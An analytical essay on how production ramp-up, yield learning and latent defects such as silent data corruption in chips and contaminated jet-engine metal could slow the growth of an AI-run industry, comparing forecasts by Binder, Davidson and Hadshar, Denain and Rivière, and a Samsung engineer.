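The gains reported inside factories are mostly in detecting problems. Intel used a group of AI agents for eight months to monitor important equipment in its chip factories. 이 (2026), in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, reports that the agents spotted signs of trouble 30% faster and that one case alone saved about $7.5 million a year. Faster detection saves wafers that a faulty machine would have spoiled and probably reduces noise in experiments, but it does not by itself reduce the number of cycles a new process needs.

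Intel also wants AI agents to prepare decisions, improve production flow and assign jobs to robots. In *Wie Intel seine Chipfabriken auf KI-Agenten vorbereitet*, Christa (2026) cautions that moving to a fully autonomous factory has pitfalls, even for Intel, which has been automating its factories for decades.

### Designing the problem away

A designer can sometimes avoid a problem that would take many trials to solve. Tesla did this by removing the battery mats that its robot could not pick up, and TSMC did it by keeping copper in its finest wires.

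A more general method is to design the product to tolerate larger errors. Suppose a part works if its width is within 3 micrometres of the target, and the machine's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. About one part in 370 will fail. If the designer changes the product to tolerate errors of up to 5 micrometres, only about one in 1.7 million will fail. Matching that improvement with a more precise machine would require cutting the standard deviation by 40%, which could take many learning cycles.

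The calculation assumes that large errors are as rare as the normal distribution predicts. A worn bearing or a bad batch of material can easily make them more common, and engineers may not find out until they have made many parts. Wide tolerances also have drawbacks, since a thicker seal makes a watch bulkier and wider gaps between wires make a chip larger.

An AI that wanted only to expand industry quickly might accept bulkier robots and slower chips, which would leave it much less to learn. But an AI competing to make the best chips would face the same pressure as Intel and TSMC to work close to the limit.

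### Where the savings run out

All these methods work best when the cause of a problem is close to its effect and somebody is measuring both. A process with 5,000 steps has about 12.5 million pairs of steps. Physics rules out an interaction between almost all of these pairs, and a superintelligence could probably rule out more than people can. But a short loop can miss an interaction between distant steps, such as the Samsung engineer's steps 50 and 350, and a simulation of one step leaves it out.

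To be 95% sure that a fault affects fewer than one unit in 10,000, engineers have to test about 30,000 units in a row without finding it. They can test fewer if they understand the cause and can measure how close each unit comes to failing.

Some processes also take a fixed time. If cells in a drug factory divide once a day, growing a millionfold takes 20 days, and better planning does not make them divide faster. An engineer can start with more cells or look for a faster-growing strain, but the new strain would need its own tests. Tests of how long a product lasts can also speed up ageing only so far.

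### Fewer trials, faster trials or none

There is strong evidence that a better designer would need fewer trials. Algorithms beat experts at fine-tuning, factorial experiments halve the number of wafers in a simple case, and chemical firms learn much of what they need in the laboratory. We know less about how far the number of successive cycles would fall, because almost nobody has measured it. In the ten-cycle example, the evidence is reasonably consistent with a superintelligence needing two to five full-length cycles. Intel seems to have taken 18A from very poor to usable yields in the time of about four full passes, with human engineers in charge.

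Trials can also become faster, though AI is often not the main reason. For decades, firms have been able to speed them up with short loops, parallel experiments and empty queues, but they use these methods sparingly, mainly because of the cost.

The case for no trials is weak when a process is really new. Suppose a design depends on 50 choices that nobody has tested together, and the designer is 99% likely to be right about each. If the choices are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is about 61%. At 95% for each choice it is 8%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. Being 99.9% sure of each choice is realistic for a familiar product with generous tolerances, such as a steel bracket. In chipmaking, it would require much more accurate models than those SK hynix or Lam Research describe.

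## Defects that appear only after large-scale use

Even a designer who got a new product right in a single trial would not know how long it would last. Some units contain latent defects, flaws that pass factory tests and cause failure only during use. These defects don't lower the yield, so a factory can finish its ramp and ship a product for years before anyone finds them.

### Early failures, random failures and wear-out

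Engineers often plot a product's failure rate against its age. The curve tends to start high, drop to a long flat stretch and eventually rise again, like the side view of a bathtub.

Weak units cause the high failure rate at the start. If a speck of dust has narrowed a wire in a chip to a fraction of its proper width, the wire may conduct well enough to pass a test and then burn out within weeks. Along the flat stretch, units fail at random, for example in a power surge, and an old unit is no more likely to fail than a new one. The rise at the end comes from wear, which affects sound units too. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) add in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that chips can wear unevenly, because a heavily used part may weaken before the rest.

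Chip makers run new chips hot and at high voltage, a process called burn-in, so that weak ones fail before sale, but some weak chips survive. Google returns a selection of the faulty chips from its data centres to their makers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29% of the returned chips failed tests they had passed when new.

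A chip with a narrowed wire that still conducts will pass any test of whether the chip works. Other flaws already cause errors when a chip leaves the factory, but only at certain voltages, temperatures or speeds. Testing every combination would take far too long, because chip makers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical.

### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose engineers test *n* units and none fails. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Testing 1,000 units without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates above 0.3%.

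The same rule applies to hours of use. Chip engineers count failures in FIT, and one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. To show that a chip's failure rate is no higher than one FIT, they need about three billion device-hours without a failure, which would take 100,000 chips running for 3.4 years. IBM's target for undetected errors in one of its processors was 114 FIT, or about one error per processor every 1,000 years. Showing that the processor met this target would still take 1,000 processors running for three years without such an error.

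Such low rates matter in machines with many parts. If a robot had 10,000 vital parts, each with a failure rate of one FIT, it would break down about once every 11 years. A million of these robots would have ten breakdowns an hour.

Engineers could collect three billion device-hours by running 30 million chips for 100 hours, but this would not reveal a fault that starts after two years. Testing more chips can replace testing for longer only on the flat part of the bathtub curve, where the failure rate doesn't depend on age. An AI with huge factories therefore couldn't find such faults sooner just by testing more units.

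### Speeding up ageing

Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical changes that wear things out. Engineers estimate the effect with the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*T*₁ is the temperature in normal use and *T*₂ is the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier atoms must cross for the damage to occur.

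If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a chip that normally runs at 55°C (328 K) ages about 78 times as fast in a test at 125°C (398 K). The three billion device-hours then fall to about 39 million, which 39,000 chips could complete in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

However, the result depends heavily on the activation energy, which differs from one kind of damage to another:

| Activation energy | Acceleration | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours of testing |
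|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6 times | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 times | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 times | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 269 times | 31 years |

If engineers assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the real figure is 0.3 eV, they will think they have tested the equivalent of nearly nine years of use when they have tested nine months.

Heat can also cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use. A plastic clip that softens at 110°C will fail in the test but may last for decades in a product that never gets so hot. An oven can also prevent a failure by driving out the moisture that would have corroded a part in a humid room. Some products fail from causes that a hot oven doesn't reproduce. Solder joints can crack after thousands of cycles of warming and cooling, but a chip that spends six weeks at 125°C goes through only one cycle.

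### Intel's ageing processors

Intel began selling its 13th generation of desktop processors in October 2022 and the 14th a year later. Some of these processors gradually became unstable and caused computers to crash. Intel announced in September 2024, almost two years after the first of them went on sale, that it had confirmed the root cause.

Thomas Hannaford of Intel traced the instability in 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors to a circuit that distributes the clock signal, the regular pulses that synchronize a processor's parts (*Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*). High voltage and heat aged the circuit until the pulses became uneven. An affected processor then needed more voltage to run reliably.

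Intel identified four situations that could cause this. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended. The processors' microcode, the low-level software that controls them, let some models run too fast while hot. The microcode also requested high voltages too often and for too long. Together with the motherboard's software, it could raise the voltage even when the computer was nearly idle.

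Intel could correct most of this with software, and released microcode updates in June, August and September 2024. The August update limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts, but Intel described it as a preventive measure for processors that had no symptoms yet. Software could slow the ageing but not reverse it, so owners of damaged processors needed new ones. Intel later issued another update after investigating reports from computers that had run for days under light load.

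If Intel's lifetime tests used only the voltages its engineers intended, they could not have revealed the problem at any temperature. Better engineers might have found part of it quickly, because anyone measuring a processor's voltage in ordinary use could have seen that it was too high. Finding out how much damage that voltage would do was harder, and required either a good model of how the circuit aged or enough time to observe the damage.

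Hannaford gives no figure for how many processors were damaged, and ordinary checks could miss the damage. One customer who commented on the announcement had a processor that passed Intel's diagnostic tool, but when the customer tested its 24 cores one at a time, one made a gross arithmetic error within 11 seconds. This is only one person's account, but it plausibly illustrates how a short, general test can miss a local fault.

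### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Intel's customers knew something was wrong because their computers crashed. In silent data corruption, however, a chip produces a wrong result and the computer keeps running without reporting an error.

Facebook, now Meta, traced one such case to a single core of one processor. Files were disappearing from a database because the decompression software sometimes calculated their size as zero. After a long investigation, engineers found that core 59 correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142, but calculated that of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The computer's logs showed nothing unusual. Dixit and colleagues report that tests on hundreds of thousands of machines eventually found hundreds of processors with silent faults.

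Google noticed faulty chips in 2016 or 2017. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021) called the unreliable cores "mercurial" and warned that a small change in software could greatly change how often they made errors. By 2025, Google had much better figures. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 per million chips have manufacturing defects that escape factory tests, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 of those 5,000 corrupt data silently. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, and says that some chips begin to fail only after months of use.

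These faults cause errors so rarely that a short test will probably miss them. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor gave a wrong result about once every 1,200 hours. If the errors came at random, a five-minute test would catch such a processor about once in 15,000 attempts. Errors are still frequent across a large group of chips. If 100 of 100,000 AI chips were faulty, and each made errors at the median rate that Google measured in AI training, the group would produce a wrong result about every 11 hours.

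Google found most of the faulty machines only after they had started work. On one widely used type of server, a few days of testing before the machines began work caught 12% of the faulty ones. Later tests caught 29%, engineers found 49% by following up crashes and other suspicious events, and checks in important software caught the last 10%.

Several times, Google's engineers found fewer bad chips and thought their tests had become thorough, then ran different tests and found many more. The faults are also hard to diagnose. Google sends less than 10% of its defective chips back to the makers for detailed study, and the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those.

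*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) shows that these defects are hard to detect partly because the errors depend on what else the chip has just been doing. A defective chip can carry out the same instruction on the same numbers twice and get it right only once. The researchers' tool repeats individual instructions within ordinary programs and compares the results. Among more than 3,000 suspect servers at Google, it detected 100 defective ones, and its checks caught 39% more than the checks already built into the same programs. Of the defective servers the researchers analysed closely, only one made errors when running a single instruction by itself. The others made errors only when running longer sequences, in some cases whole programs.

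ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had a similar experience with the processors it uses to train AI. Standard artificial tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The faults often developed with age and appeared only with particular training data. ByteDance therefore built a system that repeats the exact calculation that failed, using the same data, and has used it to handle 40 incidents.

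So far, the companies' main remedy is to keep testing chips that are already in use. Meta (2022) found that very short tests, run alongside normal work, took 15 days to find 70% of the faults it was detecting. Longer tests during maintenance took about six months to find as many, but also caught faults that the short tests missed.

### Contaminated metal in aircraft engines

Pratt & Whitney makes some of the fast-spinning disks in its jet engines by compacting metal powder into solid metal. Some of the powder made between late 2015 and the autumn of 2021 was contaminated. A contaminated disk can pass inspections and work normally for thousands of flights while a crack grows inside it. If the disk breaks, pieces can tear through the engine casing and hit the aircraft.

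Engineers first identified the problem in March 2020 on an older engine model, the V2500, according to AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections*. In December 2022, a compressor rotor broke apart in a newer engine on an Airbus A320neo, and the pilots aborted the takeoff. The manufacturer's analysis linked the failure to a similar flaw in the powder. FAA (2024), a directive from the US aviation regulator, concluded that the affected parts could fail "significantly earlier than previously determined".

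The earliest suspect powder was therefore more than four years old when engineers first identified the problem, and more than seven when the company disclosed the wider problem in July 2023. Production of suspect powder continued for about 18 months after the first discovery. About 3,000 engines might contain affected parts, according to Aviation Week's *Revamped PW1100G Inspection Timing Could Ground 650 A320neos In Early 2024* (2023).

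Pratt & Whitney cleaned up its powder production but also had to deal with the engines already in service. Its parent company, RTX (2023), expected to remove 600 to 700 more engines for workshop visits by the end of 2026 than it had planned. Mechanics had to check disks with ultrasound every 2,800 to 3,800 flights and replace them after 5,000 to 7,000. RTX took a charge of about $3 billion. Workshops were so full that an engine could be away for 300 days, and RTX expected as many as 650 A320neos to be out of service at once.

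Unlike the ageing in Intel's processors, this contamination was present from the start. Better inspection of the powder or the new disks might have found it years earlier, without waiting for a crack. But the company called the condition rare, so inspectors would have had to examine a lot of metal and know what they were looking for.

### What a superintelligence could change

A better understanding of the physics of failure would probably save the most time. A superintelligence that understood how a clock circuit ages, atom by atom, could predict the circuit's life from its voltage and temperature, and would know which kinds of damage a hot oven speeds up. It could also examine every chip that fails in use, whereas Google can afford to have only a few of them studied. But a prediction depends on its inputs, so it will be wrong if, for example, a designer enters the intended voltage and the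 finished machine uses a higher one.

A superintelligence could also test products for longer. A factory that makes ten million chips a year needs about 95 test positions to test each chip for five minutes, and about 4,600 to test each for four hours. Human managers rarely accept that cost, but an owner who wanted reliable machines might. Chips can also test themselves after they leave the factory. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that stores test patterns in cheap memory beside the chip and runs them while the chip is in use. It adds about 1% to chip area and power use and slows the chip by 3%.

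Redundant hardware helps when failures are independent. Suppose one chip in a thousand is defective, and three chips do every calculation and use the majority answer. The chance that two or more of the three are defective is about three in a million. Using three chips triples the hardware, so it makes more sense for a robot's emergency brake than for all of its computing. Repeating a small sample of calculations on other chips needs less hardware. It lets some errors through but eventually exposes a chip that keeps making them.

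An AI that ran a whole industry could monitor and compare all of its machines. Google already does a simple version of this by looking for processors whose crashes are concentrated on one core. In more than 70% of the flagged cases, further tests showed that the core was corrupting data. A superintelligence could look for much subtler patterns, such as robots from one batch using slightly more power each month.

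The speed of repair depends on what has to change. Intel could send out new microcode within weeks of writing it, whereas Pratt & Whitney's mechanics had to take engines apart. Much of the 300-day wait came from crowded workshops, so robots and a large stock of spare disks could have shortened it. Designers can also make it easy to replace the parts they trust least.

None of these methods ages a machine. If a machine is designed to work eight hours a day, its owner can run a few units around the clock and put two years of use on each in eight months. But robots in an automated factory would probably work day and night anyway, so the owner could not get ahead of normal use this way.

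### Copying a machine before its flaw appears

Most faulty chips in data centres have individual defects, and the chips next to them work properly. A design flaw, however, affects most or all of the chips made from that design, as Vavelidou and colleagues note. The faster an owner copies a design, the more machines will contain such a flaw before the first machine fails.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 new machines and each builds one copy of itself a year. A flaw in the design makes every machine fail when it is two years old. After two years there are 4,000 machines, all with the flaw, and only the original 1,000 have failed. Suppose the owner finds the cause immediately and builds only corrected machines from then on:

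| Year | Working machines without the flaw | Working machines with the flaw, corrected from year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

The flaw eventually destroys the first 4,000 machines, but it sets growth back by only one year, because most of them build corrected copies before they fail. If the owner needs another year to find a fix, and keeps building flawed machines in the meantime, the setback grows to about 16 months.

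Faster copying spreads the flaw much further but can make the setback shorter. If the machines doubled every three months, 256,000 flawed machines would exist when the first 1,000 failed. If the design were corrected immediately, the setback would be only about three days, because nearly all the machines would be young and could build many corrected copies before they failed.

This works only if the flawed machines can safely keep running. Airlines had to take engines out of service for inspection even though most had not failed, because a broken disk could bring down an aircraft. If the owner had to scrap every flawed machine after two years and start again with 1,000 corrected ones, growth would be set back two years, whether the number of machines doubled every year or every three months.

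The owner could limit the damage by building two different designs, so that a flaw in one left the other half of the machines working, but this would require two ramps. The designs would also have to use different materials and suppliers. FlightGlobal reported that Pratt & Whitney's contaminated powder affected the A320neo's engines and the versions that power the Airbus A220 and Embraer's E2 jets.

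Another precaution is to take a few of the oldest machines apart every month and look for cracks, corrosion or other wear. A crack that breaks a part after 24 months may be visible after 12. In the example with yearly doubling, if the crack were found then, there would be 2,000 flawed machines instead of 4,000. If the number of machines doubled every three months, there would be 16,000 instead of 256,000.

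## How fast AI-run industry could grow

If robots can build factories that make more robots, industrial growth compounds at a rate that depends on how long each round of building takes. A slow ramp-up lengthens the round, because a new factory contributes little to building the next one until its faults are fixed. Some researchers expect a fully automated industry to double in size about once a year. The Samsung engineer expects AI to make only a small difference to chipmaking in its first few years.

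### From directed workers to nanotechnology

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines replace those workers and build more machines like themselves. In the third, extremely small machines (nanotechnology) build a very wide range of structures.

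Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, organisations become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round down.

This is probably too high. Better instructions can't get ten times as much out of a machine that already runs day and night, as many do in chip factories. Damon Binder is also more cautious about the gap between good and average firms in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A plant that outperforms 90% of its industry gets roughly 50% more output than average from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest comes from things like pricing, location and measurement error. That would raise the average plant's output by perhaps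 15%.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that today's physical capital takes about two years to produce its own value, because American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of it to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. They expect superhuman management to shorten this to a year or less.

Their other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would soon require new factories, each built in weeks. After allowing for this and for cheaper engineering, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. They describe the note as rough, and in one line of its appendix they estimate that the first doublings would take a few years instead.

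They then expect growth to accelerate, because an industry that can make robots at half the cost can make them twice as fast. From studies based on Wright's law, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost halved. Suppose the cost halves every three doublings, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The first three doublings then take 36 months, the next three take 18, and the following sets of three take nine, four and a half, and just over two. In less than six years, there are about 33,000 times as many robots.

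That calculation assumes costs fall as soon as output rises. In the fifth round, engineers would have about ten weeks to halve the cost of a robot, which is less time than a leading chip factory needs to finish one wafer. The experience curves come from much slower expansions, so they are poor evidence about doublings this fast.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed at which AI-run industry could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI accepts that such comparisons prove physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build.

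### An economy that copies itself

Binder's estimate is based on input-output tables, which the US government compiles by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity and ore it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. The estimate also uses companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

Binder first replaces every worker in the tables with robots and computing. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost without a break. The economy has to produce these robots and computers, just as it produces trucks and lathes.

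He then assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. As Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, people now consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would be pointless today because nobody could staff them. An economy that can manufacture its own workers has no such limit, so it can use its output to expand.

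The last step is to find the fastest growth rate at which each industry can supply all the others. The calculation is simple for an economy with only one good, which serves as both material and machine. Suppose each $1 of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of material, wears out *d* dollars of equipment and requires *b* dollars of equipment to be in place. The growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

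If materials cost 40 cents, wear costs 10 cents and the equipment is worth 80 cents, *g* is about 0.63 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.1 years. Binder solves the equivalent problem for 398 industries at once. The solution also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, in which machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an AI-run economy would double every 1.2 years if machines worked the hours they do now, and about every 11 months if they stopped only for maintenance. Starting from the 11-month estimate, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time to 1.5 years. Costlier mining, a move away from fossil fuels and construction delays instead lengthen it to 1.2 years, or to about 2.2 years if people also consume a good part of the output. These estimates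 use American data, but data from other rich countries give broadly similar results.

These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so investors would first have to expand the industries that build machines. Binder uses energy production to track this change because every industry needs energy. Energy production is slow to expand because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder expects it to double in about four years, then double again in only two more.

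He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. The robots run the kinds of factories that existed in 2017, using methods that people already knew how to make work. The model is therefore conservative about what AI might invent, but it also leaves out the difficulty of getting an invention to work.

### What a slow ramp would add

Binder also tested how construction lags affect the first doubling. A lag is the time between spending resources on new capital and getting output from it. With machines running around the clock, he finds:

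| Average lag | First doubling of energy production | Further time to the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Half a year | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| One year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

Each extra month of lag delays the first doubling by about three months. Delays add up because a new power plant may need turbines from a new factory, which needs machine tools from another new factory.

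A ramp can be treated as extra lag. Suppose construction causes an average lag of half a year, and each new factory then takes 12 months to climb steadily from no output to full output. The factory loses half a year's production during the ramp, which has roughly the same effect as another six months of lag. Energy production would then take 5.6 years to double instead of 4.1. With a two-year ramp, the doubling time would be about seven years if the trend continued beyond Binder's figures.

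This overstates the effect in one way, since roads and power lines don't have to raise their yield. But ramps would matter more in a fast-growing economy than they do today. If industry doubled every year, half its capacity would be less than a year old. Binder's data come from a slowly growing economy, in which most factories finished their ramps long ago.

Lags also become more costly as machines improve. Binder demonstrates this with a simple formula. If capital would grow at a rate *r* without any delay, and new capital takes *τ* years to start working, then the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

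*g* = *r* × exp(−*g* × *τ*)

An *r* of 0.8 a year is close to Binder's estimate for round-the-clock work. The table compares it with an economy whose machines are ten times as productive:

| Lag | Doubling time, *r* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *r* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| Half a year | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| One year | 17 months | 5 months |

The better machines make growth ten times as fast if there is no lag, but only a little more than three times as fast with a one-year lag. A superintelligence that had already improved its machines would therefore have good reason to work on shortening construction and ramps.

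In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each industry its own delays, including the time needed to get a new chip factory working properly. He lists chip yields and the hardening of concrete among the things that AI cannot speed up without limit. But he assumes that AI would cut most such delays to about a third, and the time to make an advanced wafer from 90 days to 30. Wafers spend much of that time waiting, so 30 days may be possible. However, short queues require spare machines, while he also assumes that factories use their machines as fully as they can.

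Binder reaches doubling times of four to eight months by also changing production methods. Some changes look safe, such as not building offices for people who no longer work there. Others would require new ramps. He lets industries return to methods from as early as 1947 if those methods need less capital, but Fogbank's makers had trouble repeating a process from the 1980s. He also assumes that factories could use cheaper, less durable equipment. His more ambitious estimates of how much cheaper it could be came from the AI model Claude and were not based on measurements. The one-year doubling time is better supported than the four-month one.

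Even the one-year figure depends on robots being able to do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder calculates what the equipment could do, and somebody would still have to finance it, permit it and get it running.

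### How many robots the world could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière ask the narrower question of how many robots the world could make three years after robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out the help robots could give in building more robots.

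The analysis begins with past cases in which war suddenly raised demand. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means that production was twice the previous year's. The doubling times follow from the growth factors.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
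| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases judged most comparable, which exclude the extremes of drones and rubber, the growth factor rose 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold. These figures record actual output, so they already include the factories' ramps. They suggest that people can double production of a complicated machine in well under a year, at least when a government can order car plants to switch to making tanks. But the synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build even with enormous government funding.

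Robots would first need factories, which take at least six months to build even in China. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

The estimate of floor space depends on a production ramp that has not happened yet. It is based on RoboFab, a plant that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of that target. If output peaked at 500 a year, ten million robots would take 12 times as much space as they estimate.

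The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid uses six, so even if all of them went into humanoids, production would be limited to about 500,000 robots a year. The same calculation for cycloidal reducers, with about two million made a year and four used per robot, gives the same limit.

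That ceiling is about 30 times current humanoid production, and it can rise. Reducers need accuracy of micrometres, not nanometres, and manufacturers can make them without cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Designers could also use simpler hands, since much warehouse work doesn't require fine finger movements.

If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Extrapolating from wartime growth rates alone would give 10–30 million. Their forecast is lower because building factories and expanding the supply of gears would take up much of the first year.

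AI managers and robot workers would presumably do better than this. But they would start with the same shortage of factories and gears, so they could speed up an expansion more easily after the first factories opened.

### The view from a chip factory

The Samsung engineer is much less optimistic about what AGI could do for chipmaking. The output of advanced chips is on course to grow 14% a year. With AGI, the engineer expects growth of 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots also become available. After three years, the world would be making only about 8–11% more advanced chips than it would without AGI.

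One reason is the supply of EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, at about $300 million each. Of the essay's two supply figures, about 65 a year is right and 65 a quarter is wrong. ASML (2026) gives a capacity of around 65 standard EUV machines for the whole of 2026. The company sold 67 new lithography machines of all types in the first quarter, so the essay's quarterly figure may be based on that total instead of on EUV machines alone.

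ASML is expanding much faster than the engineer's forecast might suggest. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). It plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027, and in July it was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110, more than twice the 2025 total, in 2028.

The engineer is right that EUV machines are scarce. In October, ASML said that even its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026).

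The scarcity of EUV machines does not obviously hold growth to 18%, though. Chip output depends on all the machines in use, old and new. Suppose chip makers had 300 at the end of 2025 and retired none. Adding 65, 85 and 110 in 2026, 2027 and 2028 would bring the total to 560, an increase of about 23% a year. Chip output would grow more slowly, because newer chips need more layers printed with EUV, as Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* also mentions. But ASML's plans alone seem to allow growth at least close to what the engineer expects with AGI.

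The engineer would reconsider if AGI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's existing plan covers about a third of that increase. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for a machine, but assembling one and setting it up in a chip factory takes about seven to nine. Binder similarly attributes the long delivery times for aircraft and turbines mostly to queues. ASML could shorten its queue by building more assembly halls, but its suppliers, including the makers of its optics, would have to expand too. Most of these expansions would copy something that already works.

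The engineer's next reason is yield, which leading-edge factories have usually needed one to two years of physical runs to raise. But a company that only wanted more of the existing chips could copy a factory with a mature process, so slow yield learning delays better chips more than it delays increased production of existing ones.

The engineer also mentions physical processes that take a fixed time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment may have to run for weeks or months before slow failures appear. These delays are short compared with the two to four years that the essay allows for building an advanced chip factory.

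Construction time probably explains more of the low forecast than any of these limits. If AGI arrived today and construction started tomorrow, many of the new factories would open after the forecast period had ended. Until then, AI could mainly improve factories that already existed or were under construction. Growth also starts slowly in Binder's model, where energy production doesn't double in the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. The engineer and Binder therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest, since the engineer is forecasting the first few years and Binder is mostly forecasting what comes later.

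Binder and the engineer do disagree about robots. The engineer notes that advanced chip factories are already automated except for maintenance and repair, and thinks that perfectly reliable robots might raise production by less than 1%. That estimate is reasonable for a factory that is already running, but the essay barely covers robots that build lithography machines and new factories, where Binder expects much of the growth.

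The engineer also assumes AI that does office work at ten times human speed, which is well short of superintelligence. AI that was faster than today's engineers but no better would still need nearly as many trial runs. A superintelligence might need far fewer, or might find a way to print fine patterns without EUV machines. The engineer sees no plausible route to such a breakthrough but accepts that it would change the forecast.

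Even if chip output did grow slowly, it might not hold back the rest of industry. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that total output depends on its "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. Whether chips would be a weak link depends on how many an automated worker needs. The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. Matching the thinking of a billion workers would then take about 60 million chips. But plausible estimates of the computing needed span a factor of 10,000. If the true figure were 100 times the central estimate, the same work would take six billion chips, and chip production could easily limit the rest of industry.

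Binder argues that if one task in 20 couldn't be automated, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Moving workers doesn't speed up a ramp, however, because extra workers can't make a wafer finish sooner. Running more factories in parallel could make up for the slow start of each one, if there were enough machines to equip them.

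### Copying factories and inventing technologies

Ramp-up time is a fairly weak objection to fast growth if an AI copies factories that already work. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started, and TSMC reported that yields at its first advanced factory in Arizona were as good as those in Taiwan. An AI could start many copies at once, so their ramp-ups would overlap. Binder's yearly doubling requires little more than copying factories this way across many industries.

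Ramps matter much more to forecasts that depend on new technology. Molecular nanotechnology, which Ajeya Cotra expects within a year or two of superhuman AI becoming widespread, has no working factory to copy and no yield records. Engineers might also have to invent instruments to measure its faults.

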